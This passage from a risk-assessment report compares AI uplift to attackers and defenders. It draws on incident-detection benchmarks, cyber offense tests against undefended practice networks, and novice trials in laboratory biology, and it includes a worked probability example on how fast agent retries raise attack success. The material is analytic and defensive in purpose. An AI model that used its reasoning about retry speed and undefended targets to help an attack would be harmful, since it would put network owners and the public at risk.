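*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent correctly identified 97.1% of real incidents, compared with a typical 85–90% for experienced analysts. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, within the usual human range of 70–80%. The human figures describe analysts' general performance under time pressure, not their performance on the same cases, so the comparison doesn't measure uplift.

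None of this evidence allows a direct comparison between attackers' gains and defenders', because RAND measured completed challenges, Microsoft measured emails per minute, and Anthropic counted flaws. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of offense alone leave out the gains to defenders. A test in which both sides have AI would come closer to measuring the balance between offense and defense.

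### Why biology still differs

In cyber operations, the answer can be a program that carries out the attack, while in biology someone still has to grow the cells and handle the samples. Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on biology tasks done at a computer, but the Active Site trial found no significant gain in finishing the laboratory work.

Physical skill is only part of the reason, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice from the models also held novices back. A novice with bad advice in a laboratory may lose days before noticing, while an agent with bad information about a practice network can often run a program, see it fail and try something else within minutes.

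Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. An agent that makes 20 attempts in an afternoon has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, while a person who can make only two attempts in several weeks has a 19% chance. Coarser answers should therefore protect more in laboratory biology, where each attempt is slow, than in attacks on undefended computers, where an agent can retry quickly.

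Active defenders can make failed attempts risky in cyber operations too. An intruder whose first mistake alerts a security team may not get 20 attempts. The practice systems in RAND's tests and the Zero Energy network had no active defenders, so the agents' success there doesn't show how much protection such defenders provide.
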